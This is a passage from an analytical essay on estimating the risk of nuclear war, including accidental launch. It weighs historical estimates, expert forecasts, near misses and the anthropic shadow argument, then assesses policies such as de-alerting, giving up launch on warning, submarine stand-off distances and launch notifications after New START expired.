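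Agreement among people who all know the same few facts is weak support, and Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. He reasons that a thousand years would include about fifteen such crises and that at least one would probably end in nuclear war. Participants in the crisis disagreed about the danger. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's figures give a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, if he meant nuclear war. Bundy's figure gives 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower limit. At Bundy's odds, the chance of nuclear war across all fifteen crises would be only about 14%.

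Barrett and colleagues note that their median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%, but the two estimates are not independent, because they took their crisis rate from his 2008 paper. Hellman's estimate also covers nuclear war from every cause, while theirs covers only a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia. If both were right, deliberate attack and escalation from conventional war would have to contribute almost nothing to the risk.

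In 2008 Hellman estimated a chain of probabilities from small incidents to major crises to nuclear use. He now prefers to use fewer numbers, because each one can introduce error or bias, and he suggests that researchers might estimate only how often major crises occur. That estimate would be easier to defend, but it would leave out the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use, which is what people most want to know.

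### A model without a number

Baum and Barrett, who had worked on the 2013 model, later declined to give a figure. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios intended to cover every way a nuclear war could start. One main branch contains deliberate first strikes, with or without a conventional war beforehand. The other contains strikes by a state that wrongly believes it is retaliating, for example after a false alarm or the accidental explosion of one of its own warheads.

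Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents and matched them to the scenarios. Estimating a probability from these incidents would require judging how close each one came to war, and historians disagree too much for that. They cite the Chatham House study, which found several near disasters, and a 2017 paper by Bruno Tertrais arguing that no incident since 1945 came close. They concluded that any estimate would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken.

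Declining to estimate the risk is defensible, but it gives governments little guidance. Policymakers still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a mistaken launch, and without an estimate they may act on an unspoken guess. RAND noted in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Asking forecasters

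The remaining way to estimate the chance of war is to ask skilled forecasters or subject experts. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London within the next month. Their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a more systematic attempt. In 2024 its researchers held three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. Each scenario began with a crisis in which 25 people had died. Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

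The participants disagreed enormously. For one of the China scenarios, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, an all-out war would follow after eleven seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Some of this comes from multiplying probabilities. A person who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000, and a person who gives each step 1% gets one in 10 billion. Their estimates may not feel very far apart at any single step. People who gave the very smallest figures probably just meant "this will not happen".

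The participants also agreed less than they seemed to about how a war would come about. Each typically gave a probability of around 0.7 to 0.75 that an all-out war would take the route they considered most likely, but in every scenario the group chose at least five different routes. The specialists' choices varied as much as the forecasters'.

The Carnegie researchers still think such forecasts are useful for finding where people disagree. In one fairly consistent result, participants estimated that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45% chance that it would do so before 100 more people had died. An early alert matters for false alarms because it makes the other side more likely to believe a warning before there has been much fighting.

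Governments use such numbers whether or not they are sound. In the autumn of 2022, for example, the United States estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops at Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward. Perkovich gives a slightly different condition. Either way, the 50% was a conditional risk, not the overall one. If the chance of an encirclement had been one in ten, the risk by this route would have been 5%.

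Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson that November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was accurate. But the estimate had already had consequences. President Biden reportedly spoke of a nuclear "Armageddon", and his officials began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that the United States had hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly for fear of nuclear use, and that even a rise in the chance from 5 to 15% had to be taken seriously.

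## What decades without nuclear war can and cannot show

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ widely. People who trust deterrence and people who fear it both cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945, along with much the same list of close calls. Sagan's "catch 22 of close calls" is that an alarm that ended without a launch can count for or against the safeguards. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, observed that people's interpretation tends to follow their views on policy. Those comfortable with keeping missiles on alert usually see a system that works, while supporters of disarmament see a world living on borrowed time.

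In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps towards detonation as it fell, but a single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", stopped it. One engineer could fairly report that the switch had worked, and another that only one of several safeguards had held. They could soon settle their disagreement by testing a few hundred switches of the same type and counting the failures. Nobody can test presidents or submarine captains this way, which is much of the reason the argument about their reliability has lasted for decades.

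### The case that restraint was systematic

*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. Tertrais judged that nuclear use had ranged from not so close to very distant in these cases, and that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful.

The best argument for his view is that these 49 events involved different governments, machines and personalities, yet all ended peacefully. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of 49 peaceful endings would be about one in 560 trillion. Even if each had a 95% chance of ending peacefully, it would be only 8%. So the typical event must have been fairly safe, and it is reasonable to look for a cause.

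Supporters of deterrence, such as the American think tank Defense Priorities, attribute the absence of nuclear war to fear of its consequences. The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

Tertrais's two conclusions are in some tension, though. If an event was very distant from nuclear war, its peaceful ending is weak evidence of prudence, because it did not test anyone's prudence. He can answer that some events were distant but others did test people, as when Kennedy decided not to retaliate for the loss of the U-2. But then far fewer than 49 events count as tests. If there were only five, and each had a 60% chance of ending peacefully, there would still be about an 8% chance that all five did.

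### The case that luck played a part

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He examines three failures to learn from past crises, focusing on France, where he finds some sources of this overconfidence especially acute. He also notes that the last leading figure who lived through the Cuban crisis has died. Officials who come through a crisis remember what they decided and why, but not the dangers they never heard about, so their accounts tend to make the outcome look more controlled than it was.

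Luck, in this argument, means that the outcome also depended on things nobody had arranged, not that leaders were reckless. Weiner points out in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that Kennedy and his advisers threatened the Soviet Union without understanding that the nuclear weapons in Cuba were already usable.

This seems right, but Kennedy still deserves some credit. He held back from an invasion because he feared consequences he could not foresee, and that caution kept American troops away from weapons he had not been told about. Caution is useful partly because it protects against unknown dangers, though only when the cautious person is the one deciding.

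Weiner's argument is weaker in Petrov's case. She writes that another officer on shift that night would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting the alarm as real. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes that improbable, because Moscow would still have waited for explosions before retaliating. More generally, if a sensible decision counts as luck because a less sensible person might have been on duty, no run of sensible decisions could be evidence against luck. To test Weiner's claim, someone would have to find out how many of Petrov's colleagues would have reported the alarm as real.

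### What eighty years rule out

If the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, and *r* is that chance, then

chance of 80 years without a war = (1 − *r*)^80

The table gives the result for several values of *r*, along with the chance of at least one nuclear war over the next century if the risk stayed the same.

| Risk per year | Chance of 80 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
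|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 99.2% | 1.0% |

Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against the highest estimates of the annual risk. In 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. Either such estimates were wrong or the world has been extraordinarily lucky. A constant risk above about 3.7% a year would have given the world less than a 5% chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years, so the usual statistical standard rejects it.

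Below that level, the record quickly becomes less informative. A risk of 0.1% a year makes the record about twice as likely as a risk of 1% does, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one. The record barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, since both make 80 years without nuclear war very likely. It would take about 3,300 years without a nuclear war for the evidence to favour 0.01% over 0.1% by 20 to one.

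Even a risk of one in 1,000 a year adds up to almost a one in ten chance of nuclear war over a century.

The estimated risk therefore depends mostly on what people believed beforehand. Applied to 80 years without a nuclear war, the method of Barrett and colleagues, which starts by treating every possible annual probability of war as equally likely, gives a risk of 1.2% for the next year. Starting instead with equal weight on each factor of ten between one in a million and certainty gives about 0.14%. The two estimates differ almost ninefold, although they use the same history.

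The assumption of a constant risk is also false. Most of the danger probably came in a few weeks, above all in October 1962, and many of the other years may have added almost none. The 80 years include the period before 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and no other country could retaliate in kind. India and Pakistan have openly had them only since 1998. By the same 5% standard, 28 years without nuclear war between them rule out only risks above about 10% a year. This is a much weaker result than the one for the world as a whole.

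### The anthropic shadow

People can look back only on a history that they survived. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would now be calculating the chance of 80 years without one, so perhaps that record should not reassure anyone.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives a precise version of this worry. Its title refers to the catastrophes that people cannot find in their own past because nobody would have been left to find them. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humans survive it. Of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in five of the 50 that do. Only five of the 55 histories with survivors, or one in 11, therefore include an eruption. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the rate survivors would find in their records.

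Estimates of a catastrophe's probability based on history become less reliable the deadlier the catastrophe is. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in such an estimate.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts this arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. It describes what survivors would find in their records if the true chance of an eruption were 50%, whereas real survivors have the records and want to know the chance. They should also take into account that they survived. With a 50% chance of eruption and a 10% chance of surviving one, people would get through each period 55% of the time and through 20 periods in a row about once in 156,000 attempts. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rarer or less deadly than that. According to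 Thomas, this evidence exactly cancels the bias, so the rate in the historical record is a sound guide.

He supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, where eruptions can end all life, and Jill, who studies Earth's history from the safety of Mars. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her, and if she finds few eruptions she should conclude that they are rare. Jack has the same records. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, makes a similar point with an example in which nobody dies. It imagines a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Once people there have read the historical record, seeing the sky's colour gives them no further evidence about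 catastrophes.

I find Thomas's argument convincing, though it assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas admits that this assumption is disputed, and some philosophers who work on this kind of reasoning would not accept it.

Who is right matters much less for nuclear war. Ćirković and colleagues list nuclear war among the risks that could end humanity, but their model is mainly about natural disasters. Most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them, and almost everyone would survive the use of a single warhead against a ship. If a nuclear war left only half as many people to look back on it, the model's correction would be at most a factor of two. With a risk of 5% a year, the correction would raise the share of later observers who could look back on 80 years without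 nuclear war from 1.7% to about 3%, which is still too low to make such a risk believable.

### What the number of near misses adds

Because there has been no nuclear war, researchers often count near misses instead. Sandman, a specialist in how people respond to risk, explains in *Warning, or False Alarm?* when near misses are a good guide to the risk of disaster. Factory safety professionals know from long experience roughly how many near misses there are for each accident. That ratio is stable, so halving the near misses should roughly halve the accidents. When people have little idea how often a behaviour leads to a near miss and how often to a disaster, a near miss could equally be a sign that the behaviour is dangerous or that it is fairly safe.

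Nuclear close calls are in that position, and counting more of them doesn't help much. The Chatham House list has 13 close calls, none of which led to war. That record excludes only chances above about 21% that a close call ends in war. Over 80 years, 13 events at 21% each come to about 3.4% a year, almost the same as the limit from counting years. The political scientist Andrew Bennett expects the true number of close calls to be higher than the public one, because governments keep so much classified. If there were really 40, the limit for each would fall to about 7%, but the yearly limit would be about 3.6% because there would be three times as many close calls. Bennett thinks a fuller list could help to set a lower bound on nuclear risk. It would set a lower bound on the number of close calls, but turning that into a risk of war would still require the missing ratio.

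It is also hard to say which incidents count as near misses. In 1989 a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel by a few feet, and the danger was obvious to the guests. An article on an LSE blog uses this case to point out that many brushes with disaster are much less visible. When a false alarm occurs in a command post, there is no similar way to measure how close it came to causing a war.

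Near misses can be used to assess a check when some of them have got past it. Of NORAD's 147 calls on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, four led to a threat assessment conference, or about one in 37. That rate is a usable measure of how well the early checks worked, and a sudden rise in it would be a good reason to worry. Four conferences are far too few to measure the next check, and there are no cases of a president's decision to count.

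### Who thinks it almost happened

The evidence allows several interpretations, so people's existing theories can influence which one they accept. In one 1998 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics to judge claims that some small change would have sent history in another direction. Experts tended to reject a claim when it threatened a theory they relied on, so those who trusted nuclear deterrence were reluctant to agree that the Cold War could easily have become open war.

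Tetlock's other study looked at experts whose predictions he could check. Those who had been wrong tended to favour claims that their predictions had nearly come true. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, stressed how close the 1991 coup had come to success. Tetlock called this defence "I was almost right" and its counterpart "I was not almost wrong". Both were stronger among experts who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

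Someone who predicted nuclear war in the 1980s would be tempted by the "almost right" defence, and a deterrence theorist by the other. Agreement within one camp is therefore weak evidence. Either could still be right about the close calls, and a theory with good evidence behind it is a fair reason to doubt a story that contradicts it.

Analysts can disagree even about whether deterrence succeeded. When Putin put Russian nuclear forces on alert in February 2022, some counted it as a success for him because NATO sent no troops to Ukraine. Weiner counts it as a failure because NATO sent increasingly sophisticated weapons. She accuses defenders of deterrence of explaining away awkward cases with ad hoc hypotheses, or excuses invented to save a theory. The charge is fair, but it applies equally to people who attribute every peaceful outcome to luck.

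Near misses can also change how much risk people take. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. All read about the same questionable decisions, but some learned that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had saved it. Participants rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck nearly as favourably as the one whose mission simply succeeded.

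In another of their experiments, participants controlled a Mars rover and chose whether to drive on. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe dust storm, which would have a 40% chance of making the wheels fail. Three quarters of those who had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who had heard nothing about earlier storms.

Some of that change may be reasonable. If the 40% figure was uncertain, a few undamaged trips were a reason to lower it, just as 80 years without war are a reason to lower Snow's. But three trips without damage would happen more than one time in five even if the 40% figure was exactly right, so they could not justify so large a change in behaviour.

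Pilots can come to trust a risky practice because it hasn't yet caused an accident. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a Boeing 737 that overran a short runway and stopped near a petrol station, after a steep, fast approach that had worked before. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Airlines do learn from close calls, but they also have data from millions of flights and some actual crashes, and nuclear deterrence has no comparable record.

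Officials who judge nuclear risk are no less prone to overconfidence than anyone else. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested about 2,000 national security officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident, with a particular tendency towards false positives. Two minutes of training improved their judgements significantly. There is little reason not to use such short training, although judging a warning of attack is very different from answering a test question.

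### What opened archives could settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts that were recorded at the time. Tertrais's view would be seriously weakened if the Soviet General Staff's logs for 26 September 1983 showed that leaders had joined a conference call or sent the preliminary command. Russian records of the Norwegian rocket launch in January 1995 could also weaken it, as could an American record of an undisclosed missile attack conference.

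The same Soviet logs might also weaken the view that the outcome was luck. If officers in Moscow had dismissed the 1983 alarm before Petrov's judgement reached them, it would matter much less who was on shift that night. Results from unannounced exercises would be better evidence still. Suppose a hundred duty officers had faced a convincing false warning without knowing it was a test, and 99 had reported it as doubtful. People who attribute the outcome to luck would then have to explain why Petrov was unusual.

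Official risk assessments are the useful documents for judging the danger of accidents with the weapons themselves. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, notes that no warhead had detonated by accident in 70 years, but that the United States publishes little about how it calculates the danger and may not account enough for human error. The record would be easier to trust if those calculations included realistic rates of human error.

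Disclosures so far have supported both sides of the argument. Historians learned only decades later about the torpedo on B-59 and the short-range weapons in Cuba, which made the Cuban crisis look worse. Malinovsky's orders, and Podvig's doubts about Yeltsin's suitcase, made other episodes look somewhat better. Anyone who agrees with Bennett that the files contain more close calls should allow for them before the documents are released.

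Researchers usually request records of nights they already know were frightening, so the released documents are mostly about scares. A complete command-post log for a few ordinary months, from Moscow as well as Colorado, would show how often things went wrong and how many checks were left when somebody noticed.

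## The conflict between readiness to retaliate and safety from error

Command-post logs could show how often things went wrong, but not how much of the risk governments had accepted to be able to retaliate. Nuclear commanders must ensure that their weapons always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and never work otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that this *always/never dilemma* was at the heart of nuclear command. Sagan, in a passage that Milan reproduces, wrote that political leaders had asked the American commands to do the impossible. Both demands matter because an enemy that thinks a clever first strike could leave an arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis, while a single unintended explosion might start an escalation that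 destroys both countries.

### How each demand gets in the way of the other

A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters a code. It stops a thief or a rogue officer from using the warhead, but it also stops a loyal crew that has lost touch with everyone who holds the code. Feaver described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders tend to give subordinates more reason to find ways round them. The commanders may never hear about these workarounds, and the weapons can then be less safe in practice than on paper.

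If only one person can order a launch, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing that person. Delegating launch authority to lower commanders removes that incentive, but it increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. Hypothetically, if ten commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 1%. The political scientist Arceneaux argues that states which delegate early in a crisis endanger stability for this reason.

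Launch speed involves the same tradeoff. According to Ford, about 90% of American Minuteman missiles in the late Cold War could launch within three minutes of receiving a valid order. An enemy could not count on destroying them in their silos, but nobody would have had more than three minutes to notice that the order was a mistake.

Extra checks meant to reassure can also cause alarm. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) considers a proposal to put sound or video sensors beside missile silos so that each side could confirm that the other had not launched. If a sensor stopped transmitting during a crisis, officers might suspect tampering.

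Steps that slow a launch can make forces look vulnerable. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, once proposed storing the warheads for submarine missiles on land. Submarines would then have to return to port to collect them, and Ford points out that an enemy could destroy them there even with conventional weapons. Blair conceded that a few large warhead depots might invite an attack.

### Giving up launch on warning

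The most direct proposal is to stop planning to fire before enemy warheads land. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, argued that the United States and Russia do not need this option, because enough of their weapons would survive even a massive attack. In a hypothetical example, a country has 400 warheads in silos and 800 on submarines at sea, and an attack destroys 90% of those in the silos. A leader who waited out the attack would still have 840 warheads, which would almost certainly deter any enemy that 1,200 would.

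The same calculation is less reassuring for a country with most of its weapons on land. If it had 800 warheads in silos and 100 at sea, the same attack would leave it with 180. That is still a terrible threat, but its planners would worry that an attack might destroy more warheads than they expected, or that missile defences might stop some of the survivors.

Launch on warning has always had opponents outside the disarmament movement. The strategist Herman Kahn called reliance on it irresponsible and doubted that it deterred anyone, since an enemy might guess that "the buttons are not really connected". Richard Perle, a hawkish defence official under Reagan, said in 1982 that a president could not make a decision of that importance in the few minutes available.

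Defenders of prompt launch value the doubt it creates for an attacker. US Strategic Command has said that a rapid response complicates an opponent's planning. The Pentagon said in a Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that it would "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". This benefit is real, though small for a country with many submarines at sea.

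The United States already has a policy of not relying on launch on warning, so formally renouncing it might change little. Blair argued that the policy matters less than the vulnerability of the command system. If the president and the communications network might not survive the first explosions, leaders are under heavy pressure to launch before those explosions, whatever the policy is. Blair described the procedure as "going to war by checklist", in a passage quoted by the arms control specialist Lewis (2007) in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) therefore wanted the United States both to drop launch on warning and to build a command system that would survive an attack.

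Ford, who is much more sceptical of lowering alert levels than Blair was, also recommended better protection for command systems, so that a president could realistically choose to ride out an attack. Since people on opposite sides of the alert debate support this protection, it is probably a good use of money.

A promise not to launch on warning is fragile if the missiles can still be launched within minutes. Podvig pointed out that leaders can drop the promise just as quickly, and are most likely to do so when their screens show a large attack. The 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to remove target data from their missiles has the same weakness. American missiles now point at the open ocean by default, which would help if one were launched by accident but not if a president ordered the launch.

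James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019, proposed a delayed response option, in which a president's order to retaliate would take effect only after warheads had exploded. The president could decide while still alive, and the order would not take effect if the alarm was false. Somebody would still have to survive to confirm the explosions and pass on the order, so this option too depends on a protected command system.

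Another idea is to make missiles recallable by fitting them with a radio-controlled self-destruct device. Ford notes that Soviet submarine missiles had one for use early in flight, in case they strayed off course. But an enemy who learned the command could destroy missiles launched in a genuine retaliation. The enemy would also see missiles launched by mistake coming, and might fire its own before they were destroyed.

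### Lowering alert levels

*De-alerting* means changing weapons so that launching them takes hours or days, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles. If a launch takes six hours to prepare, a false alarm that lasts six minutes can't cause one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), American and Russian missiles have to be on high alert because both countries retain options for launching quickly. Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea, and analysts believe these are at lower levels of alert.

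In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off alert. This is not a very useful precedent, because most of those weapons were about to be scrapped anyway. American bombers also came off their 15-minute alert and have not gone back to it.

The main objection to de-alerting is that both sides might race to restore readiness in a crisis. Critics think its supporters look only at the minutes after a warning and neglect the days before one. A government that had stored its warheads would have to decide during a crisis whether to bring them out, and its opponent would probably see it do so and hurry to do the same, whereas a government that kept its missiles ready would not face that decision. Ford compares this with the summer of 1914, when Germany felt it had to mobilise before Russia finished doing so. The Obama administration considered lower alert rates in 2010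 and rejected them for this reason, although Obama had promised as a candidate to take the weapons off "hair-trigger alert".

The danger of the race depends on what the winner could do. If one side needs six hours to restore its missiles and the other needs a day, the faster side has eighteen hours in which to attack without facing a reply from those missiles. That is dangerous if the slower side has no other nuclear weapons. If it also has submarines at sea that are ready to fire, the winner gains very little, and it would still take a lot to make a first strike worthwhile. The objection is therefore strong against plans that would disarm the submarines too, and much weaker against taking American land-based missiles off alert. It is stronger against doing the same in Russia, which depends more on its land-based missiles.

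Keeping only some weapons on alert would not necessarily reduce the pressure to launch early. Several proposals would have left each side with about 500 warheads on alert. Podvig calculated that, if Russia arranged such a force in its usual way, fewer of its missiles would survive an American first strike than with its 2005 force. Russian planners would then have as much reason as before to launch early.

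Podvig proposed lowering alert in secret to avoid a race to restore it. Each country would keep its missiles off alert most of the time and regularly return them to alert, without announcing the changes or letting the other country check. An attacker would never know when the missiles were off alert, so it would have to assume that all of them were ready. Neither country would see the other restoring its readiness, so neither would be prompted to race. Podvig argued that advocates of de-alerting had treated preventing a launch on a false alarm and verifying reduced readiness as a single aim. In his view, a missile that can't launch is safe from a false alarm whether or not a foreign inspector has seen it.

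Podvig's plan deals with the race better than any other proposal, but it depends on keeping a secret that thousands of people would share. Barrett and colleagues warned that one country might learn to detect the other's alert level first and so know exactly when to attack. They suggested that governments have teams constantly trying to detect their own lowered alerts. Ford argued that a country that can't verify its rival's de-alerting has a reason to cheat. That is a serious problem for an agreement, but Podvig's plan doesn't need one.

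Barrett and colleagues used their model of mistaken launches to test a plan to lower alert levels. They assumed that a country would be at lowered alert half the time, and that a false alarm during that time would never lead to a launch. The median yearly probability of a mistaken launch fell from 0.009 to 0.007 if one country did this and to 0.005 if both did.

In the model, both countries lower alert as often in a crisis as in calm times, which frightened governments would be unlikely to do. About half of the mean risk of 0.02 a year comes from crises. If both countries halved only the risk from calm times, the mean would fall to about 0.015, compared with 0.01 if they also kept to the plan in a crisis. They could instead stay off alert almost all the time in calm periods. Barrett and colleagues noted that this would resemble their case in which leaders never launch in calm conditions,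 where the median is 0.003.

### Keeping submarines away from the other side's coast

A missile from a nearby submarine leaves a leader almost no time to decide. If submarines stayed far enough away, their missiles would take about as long to arrive as those fired from land. Under launch on warning, the share of alarms that last longer than an American president's decision time would then fall from about 40% to about 0.3%, according to the best guesses in the alarm models.

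Barrett and colleagues found a larger effect here than from lowering alert half the time:

| Measure | Median yearly probability of a mistaken launch | The same, if leaders never launch in calm conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move them back | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
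| Both countries lower alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

In the model, moving submarines back helps only during a crisis, because an unresolved ordinary alarm can reach a leader only then. Lowering the alert level would probably help mostly in calm periods. The two measures would therefore work better together than either alone, although Barrett and colleagues did not model the combination.

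As with the model's other results, the comparison between rows is more reliable than any single number. If Russian leaders would wait for explosions before launching, extra minutes would also help them much less than the table suggests.

If both countries moved their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, the United States would have to do most of the moving. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Russia had no submarines deployed close to the American coast, so its submarine missiles would take about 25 minutes to arrive, while American submarine missiles could reach Russian targets in about 15 minutes or less. Russian patrols may have changed since then.

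American planners have reasons not to move submarines farther from Russia. A submarine close to Russia can threaten missiles and command posts before Russia can react, and Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* notes that American guidance from 2013 required forces able to attack an opponent's weapons. But that ability also makes Russian leaders fear a first strike, and reducing it is much of the reason for moving the submarines away.

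Verification is the harder problem, because submarines survive by staying hidden, and a government can't easily prove that they are far away without revealing something about their location. Barrett and colleagues also worried that a country could exploit the other's trust by sending its submarines in close for a surprise attack. Barrett later suggested that once Russia had enough warning satellites, American submarines could stay in waters those satellites covered. Russia could then see for itself that no missiles had been launched, instead of relying on a promise about distance.

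### Notifications and hotlines

Telling the other side about a launch in advance does not slow retaliation, so it largely avoids the always/never dilemma. Washington and Moscow have had a direct communications link, the "hotline", since 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of activities that might cause alarm, and since 1988 they have exchanged notices of ballistic missile launches. The notices go through permanently staffed centres that opened in the late 1980s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to assure Russia that the sudden American alert was not aimed at it.

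Launch notices and hotline calls can fail because the message doesn't arrive or isn't believed. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch in advance, but the notice most likely never reached the people watching the radar. A hotline call has to persuade someone who thinks he is under attack, and a government that had attacked would give the same reassurances. An advance notice is better evidence than a denial during an alarm, because it explains the launch before anyone is frightened.

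Sharing live warning data is more controversial. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would monitor missile launches together, but the two governments never carried out the agreement. A plan for joint warning satellites ended in 2004, mainly because of cost and friction between the organisations involved. Barrett thought Washington should consider reopening talks on a joint centre, so that Russia could tell more easily when no attack was under way. Podvig opposed the idea. He argued that if one country's sensors showed an attack that the other country did not report, officers might take the silence as deception, and in a crisis they might not have time to resolve the discrepancy. He also feared that better equipment would make Russian operators trust their system more than it deserved.

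Podvig's doubts are reasonable for live data, because two systems can contradict each other during an alarm, but they apply much less to a notice sent the day before a test. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on other states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as untenable. Russia had said in 2023 that it would continue to send the United States notices under the 1988 agreement, which covers the two countries' own long-range missiles.

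### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits, but Trump refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China.

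No negotiations took place during the six months. A source told the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

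Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association was unimpressed because the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement in 2022 and had held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

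New START never limited alert levels or launch on warning, so its end could make a false alarm more dangerous only indirectly. Each side may now add warheads to its existing missiles, which would make those in silos more tempting targets. Each side also has less reliable information about what the other has deployed, which encourages planners to assume the worst. The Arms Control Association wants all five of these countries to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to missiles already in service.

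Alert practice had changed little as the treaty neared its end. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads on ballistic missiles were on high alert in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian.

Missile defence has become a larger part of the argument. In May 2025 Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a shield for the United States that would include interceptors in space, and put its cost at $175 billion. Feaver argued in 2017 that better defences might give a president more time to assess a North Korean launch before reacting, and Ford made a similar case for defences in general. This is persuasive for an attack by a few missiles, but against a large power the effect may be the opposite. A defence that could stop 80 warheads would hardly matter against an attack with 1,500, but it would stop most of the 100 that might be left after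 an American first strike. Russian or Chinese planners who fear that outcome have a stronger reason to launch early, even if Washington intends the shield only for defence.

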